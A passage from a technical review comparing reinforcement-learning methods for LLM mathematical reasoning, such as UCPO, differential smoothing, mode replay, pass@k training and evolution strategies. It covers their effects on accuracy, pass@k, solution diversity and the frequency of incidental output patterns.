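where π(i) is its probability and the sum runs over the correct rollouts. If the B rollout in the worked group is a fifth as probable as each A rollout and τ is 0.5, B's total doubles from 0.58 to 1.15 and A's falls from 2.89 to 2.31. Unlike IPS-GRPO, UCPO never penalises a correct rollout.

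However, the probabilities of long outputs can differ enormously. If one correct answer has a log-probability 10 lower than another's, it is about 22,000 times less probable. Unless the code adjusts for length, the formula would give the less probable answer nearly all the credit that τ controls. That answer may also use the same strategy as the other, in unusual words.

Lochab and colleagues compared UCPO with other remedies on three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. The table shows changes from GRPO in percentage points, averaged over the models and five mathematics benchmarks:

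| Method | Accuracy | Pass@64 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Entropy bonus | −0.7 | +1.0 |
| KL-Cov | −0.6 | +1.0 |
| Entropy-based bonus in the advantage | −1.5 | +2.7 |
| Smaller updates on easy prompts (F-GRPO) | −1.9 | +2.4 |
| Pass@k training | −5.6 | +2.0 |
| UCPO | −0.6 | +4.0 |

UCPO had the best average pass@64 on every model, though it lowered accuracy by two points on the smallest. Its best-known result is a rise in pass@64 on AIME 2024 from 70% to 80%, or three more problems out of 30. The entropy-based advantage bonus also reached 80% on that model. UCPO raised the measure of distinct equations from 0.182 to 0.215, which is better evidence that solutions became more varied.

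Differential smoothing, by Gai and colleagues, treats successes and failures in opposite ways:

- for a correct rollout, advantage − γₚ × log π
- for a wrong rollout, advantage + γₙ × log π

Since log π is negative, every correct rollout gets a bonus, which is larger for less probable rollouts. With γₚ = 0.03, the setting used for Countdown, the bonus is 0.6 at a log-probability of −20 and 1.2 at −40. Wrong rollouts get a penalty that also grows as they become less probable, so the method encourages variety only among correct rollouts.

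On mathematics, differential smoothing improved accuracy over GRPO by 0.2 to 2.9 points and pass@64 by 0.5 to 6.7 points. Gai and colleagues also compared both methods with a base model at up to 8,192 attempts. GRPO led the base model by 9.5 points at one attempt but trailed it by 3.8 at 8,192. Differential smoothing led the base model by 12.7 points at one attempt and still led by 1.6 at 8,192. In this comparison, however, it scored slightly lower than GRPO between 16 and 128 attempts.

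(They also offer a proof that differential smoothing beats an entropy bonus on both correctness and diversity. As printed, the inequality for diversity points the wrong way for their own definition, probably because of a slip, so the experiments are the better evidence.)

*Rewarding the Unlikely* (He, Fried and Welleck, 2025) had earlier proposed a bonus for unlikely successes. The method ranks a group's rollouts by probability and gives less reward to more probable successes. According to Gai and colleagues, it works on some tasks but not on mathematical reasoning, and it can reduce correctness because it doesn't treat failures separately. They were testing a competitor to their own method, so an independent comparison would be stronger evidence.

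### Replaying one example of each mode

All these ways of sharing credit depend on the policy sampling a rare solution again. d'Aliberti and colleagues remove that dependence by storing successes. The first time a mode appears for a training prompt, their method saves that one output, and later steps train the model to imitate the saved outputs by minimising

L = −(1 / number of stored modes) × Σ (log π(example) / length of example)

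In the group of eight, modes A and B would each contribute one example with a weight of one half. The method keeps these examples out of the GRPO-style reward group and adds the imitation loss separately. It is called Re:Max when combined with MaxRL and Re:Dr when combined with Dr. GRPO.

On ModeBench, with a 0.5B model, Re:Max had a 90% higher pass@8 than plain Dr. GRPO and 1.9 times as many effective modes. Part of this gain may come from training on extra successes rather than from balancing the modes. To separate the two effects, d'Aliberti and colleagues also replayed each mode in proportion to how often the policy had found it. On Graph, equal weighting recovered about 0.6 more modes per problem than this proportional replay and raised pass@8 by 6.6 points. Averaged over all domains, equal weighting made no difference to correctness.

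They also tested whether the extra modes were useful by taking eight answers per problem and then removing an option from the task, such as an ingredient or a colour. Models trained with replay were more likely to still have a valid answer among the eight.

On the same benchmark, UCPO and several other diversity methods improved results only in some domains. However, ModeBench favours replay because its verifier identifies modes exactly, which is rarely possible for long reasoning. Replay also adds a training update on up to 16 stored examples per prompt, and it can preserve only solutions the policy has already generated.

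A KL penalty has the opposite limitation, since it preserves only the variety already present in the base model. Matching replay's diversity with a KL penalty gave a lower pass@8 on average across the three domains that allowed a comparison. The penalty did better on Python and PantryPlan, where the base model was already very varied.

### Changing the objective or the optimiser

Pass@k training rewards a set of k attempts if at least one is correct. Its effect on modes follows from the derivative of the pass@k formula. With P as the chance of a correct output,

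gradient of pass@k = k(1 − P)^(k−1) × gradient of P

For k = 4, the factor is 3.4 on a problem the model solves 5% of the time and 0.06 on one it solves 75% of the time. Training therefore shifts towards hard problems, but on any one prompt the factor is the same for A and B. With exact gradients, A still becomes more likely relative to B, following the same path as before at a different speed. Pass@k training can therefore preserve the range of problems a model can solve without preserving different solutions to the same problem.

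It also lowered accuracy more than any other method in the comparison by Lochab and colleagues, by 4.7 to 6.7 points depending on the model. Gai and colleagues report that one version collapsed on Countdown. They explain that such objectives can give correct solutions no reward, which makes the gradient noisier.

Evolution strategies replace the policy gradient. Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, add random noise to all of a model's parameters, score the altered model and repeat this N times with different noise. They then move the original parameters θ towards the noise that scored well:

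θ_new = θ + α × (1/N) × Σ z(i) ε(i)

Here ε(i) is one set of noise, z(i) is its standardised reward, and α is the step size. The method needs no backpropagation, the procedure that normally computes gradients, so it uses less memory.

Ba and colleagues gave both methods about the same amount of computation. They trained the first three models in the table on GSM8K and the last on harder mathematics problems. The first three averages cover six benchmarks, including knowledge questions and code, and the last covers four mathematics benchmarks. Each cell gives accuracy and pass@32 in per cent:

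| Model | Base | GRPO | Evolution strategies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 41.0 / 80.2 | 42.9 / 79.9 | 41.5 / 80.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 44.1 / 78.6 | 47.1 / 77.0 | 45.9 / 80.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 60.1 / 83.0 | 61.0 / 81.5 | 59.6 / 83.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 47.7 / 77.4 | 52.9 / 78.0 | 49.9 / 78.9 |

Evolution strategies preserved coverage better but improved accuracy less, and on the 7B model accuracy fell slightly below the base model's. Some of the difference in coverage may reflect less learning, since coverage losses often grow as training continues. Comparing checkpoints with equal accuracy would show whether it does. Running evolution strategies first and GRPO second comes close to that comparison on the 7B model, where it reached 52.3% accuracy and 79.2% pass@32. On the Llama model, pass@32 after the same sequence was 76.5%, lower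 than with GRPO alone.

There is also little theoretical reason to expect evolution strategies to balance modes. On average, the update follows the gradient of nearly the same expected reward, which doesn't distinguish between equally good solutions.

Evolution strategies also moved the parameters 41 to 44 times as far from their starting values as GRPO did. Abdi and colleagues had earlier found that models trained with evolution strategies lost other abilities. But Ba and colleagues found that performance on other tasks mostly held up, and attribute the earlier result to overfitting on a small training set.

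### What happens to incidental patterns

The measurements above cover only accuracy, coverage and solution modes. The effects on incidental patterns described here are only inferred from the update rules.

Balancing solution modes doesn't change how often a pattern appears if every mode produces it at the same rate. If 80% of A's outputs and 80% of B's open with "To solve this problem, we", moving credit from A to B leaves the phrase at 80%. Balancing does change the frequency of a pattern that is more common in one mode. Suppose an unwanted habit appears in 1% of A's outputs and 40% of B's. With five A outputs for every B output, it appears in 7.5% of correct answers, and with equal numbers it appears in 20.5%. Sinha and colleagues warn that greater diversity can preserve undesirable modes if the reward doesn't penalise them, and d'Aliberti and colleagues note that a valid alternative may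 still be risky or costly.

An entropy bonus acts on neutral patterns directly. In the two-branch model, counting only the entropy of the choice to use the pattern, the gradient becomes

h(1 − h) × [c₁ − c₂ − η × log-odds of h]

This has the same form as the gradient with a KL penalty, except that it pulls towards 50% instead of the base model's frequency. It therefore makes rare patterns more common and common ones rarer. With η = 0.01, the bonus pushes up a pattern at 1% as strongly as a 4.6-point advantage in success rate would. An unwanted pattern could therefore spread even if it slightly reduced success.

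Differential smoothing could favour padding, because its formula uses the log-probability of the complete output, which falls with every uncertain token. A hundred tokens of varied filler with an average log-probability of −0.2 would lower the total by 20. With the Countdown settings of γₚ = 0.03 and γₙ = 0.01, this would add 0.6 to the advantage of a correct answer and subtract 0.2 from that of a wrong one, so filler would raise the average advantage whenever accuracy was above 25%. A stock phrase would have a much smaller effect, because its later words are almost certain once it has begun. Adjusting for length would remove most of the incentive to pad.

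Replay may preserve habits along with solutions. It stores the first output found for each mode and never replaces it. If 80% of early outputs contain a habit, about 80% of the stored examples probably will too, and imitating them would pull the model back towards that frequency. ModeBench is a poor test of this because its bare answers leave little room for habits.

Pass@k training should not change the frequency of a neutral pattern on average, because multiplying a zero gradient by a prompt's weight still gives zero. Evolution strategies also have no average effect on such a pattern, but their noise could change its frequency more. Ba and colleagues cite an explanation by Hoy and colleagues for why the parameters move so far, which is that noise accumulates like a random walk in directions that barely affect reward. Changes to a neutral pattern lie in such directions, so its frequency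 might drift further from the base model's than under GRPO.
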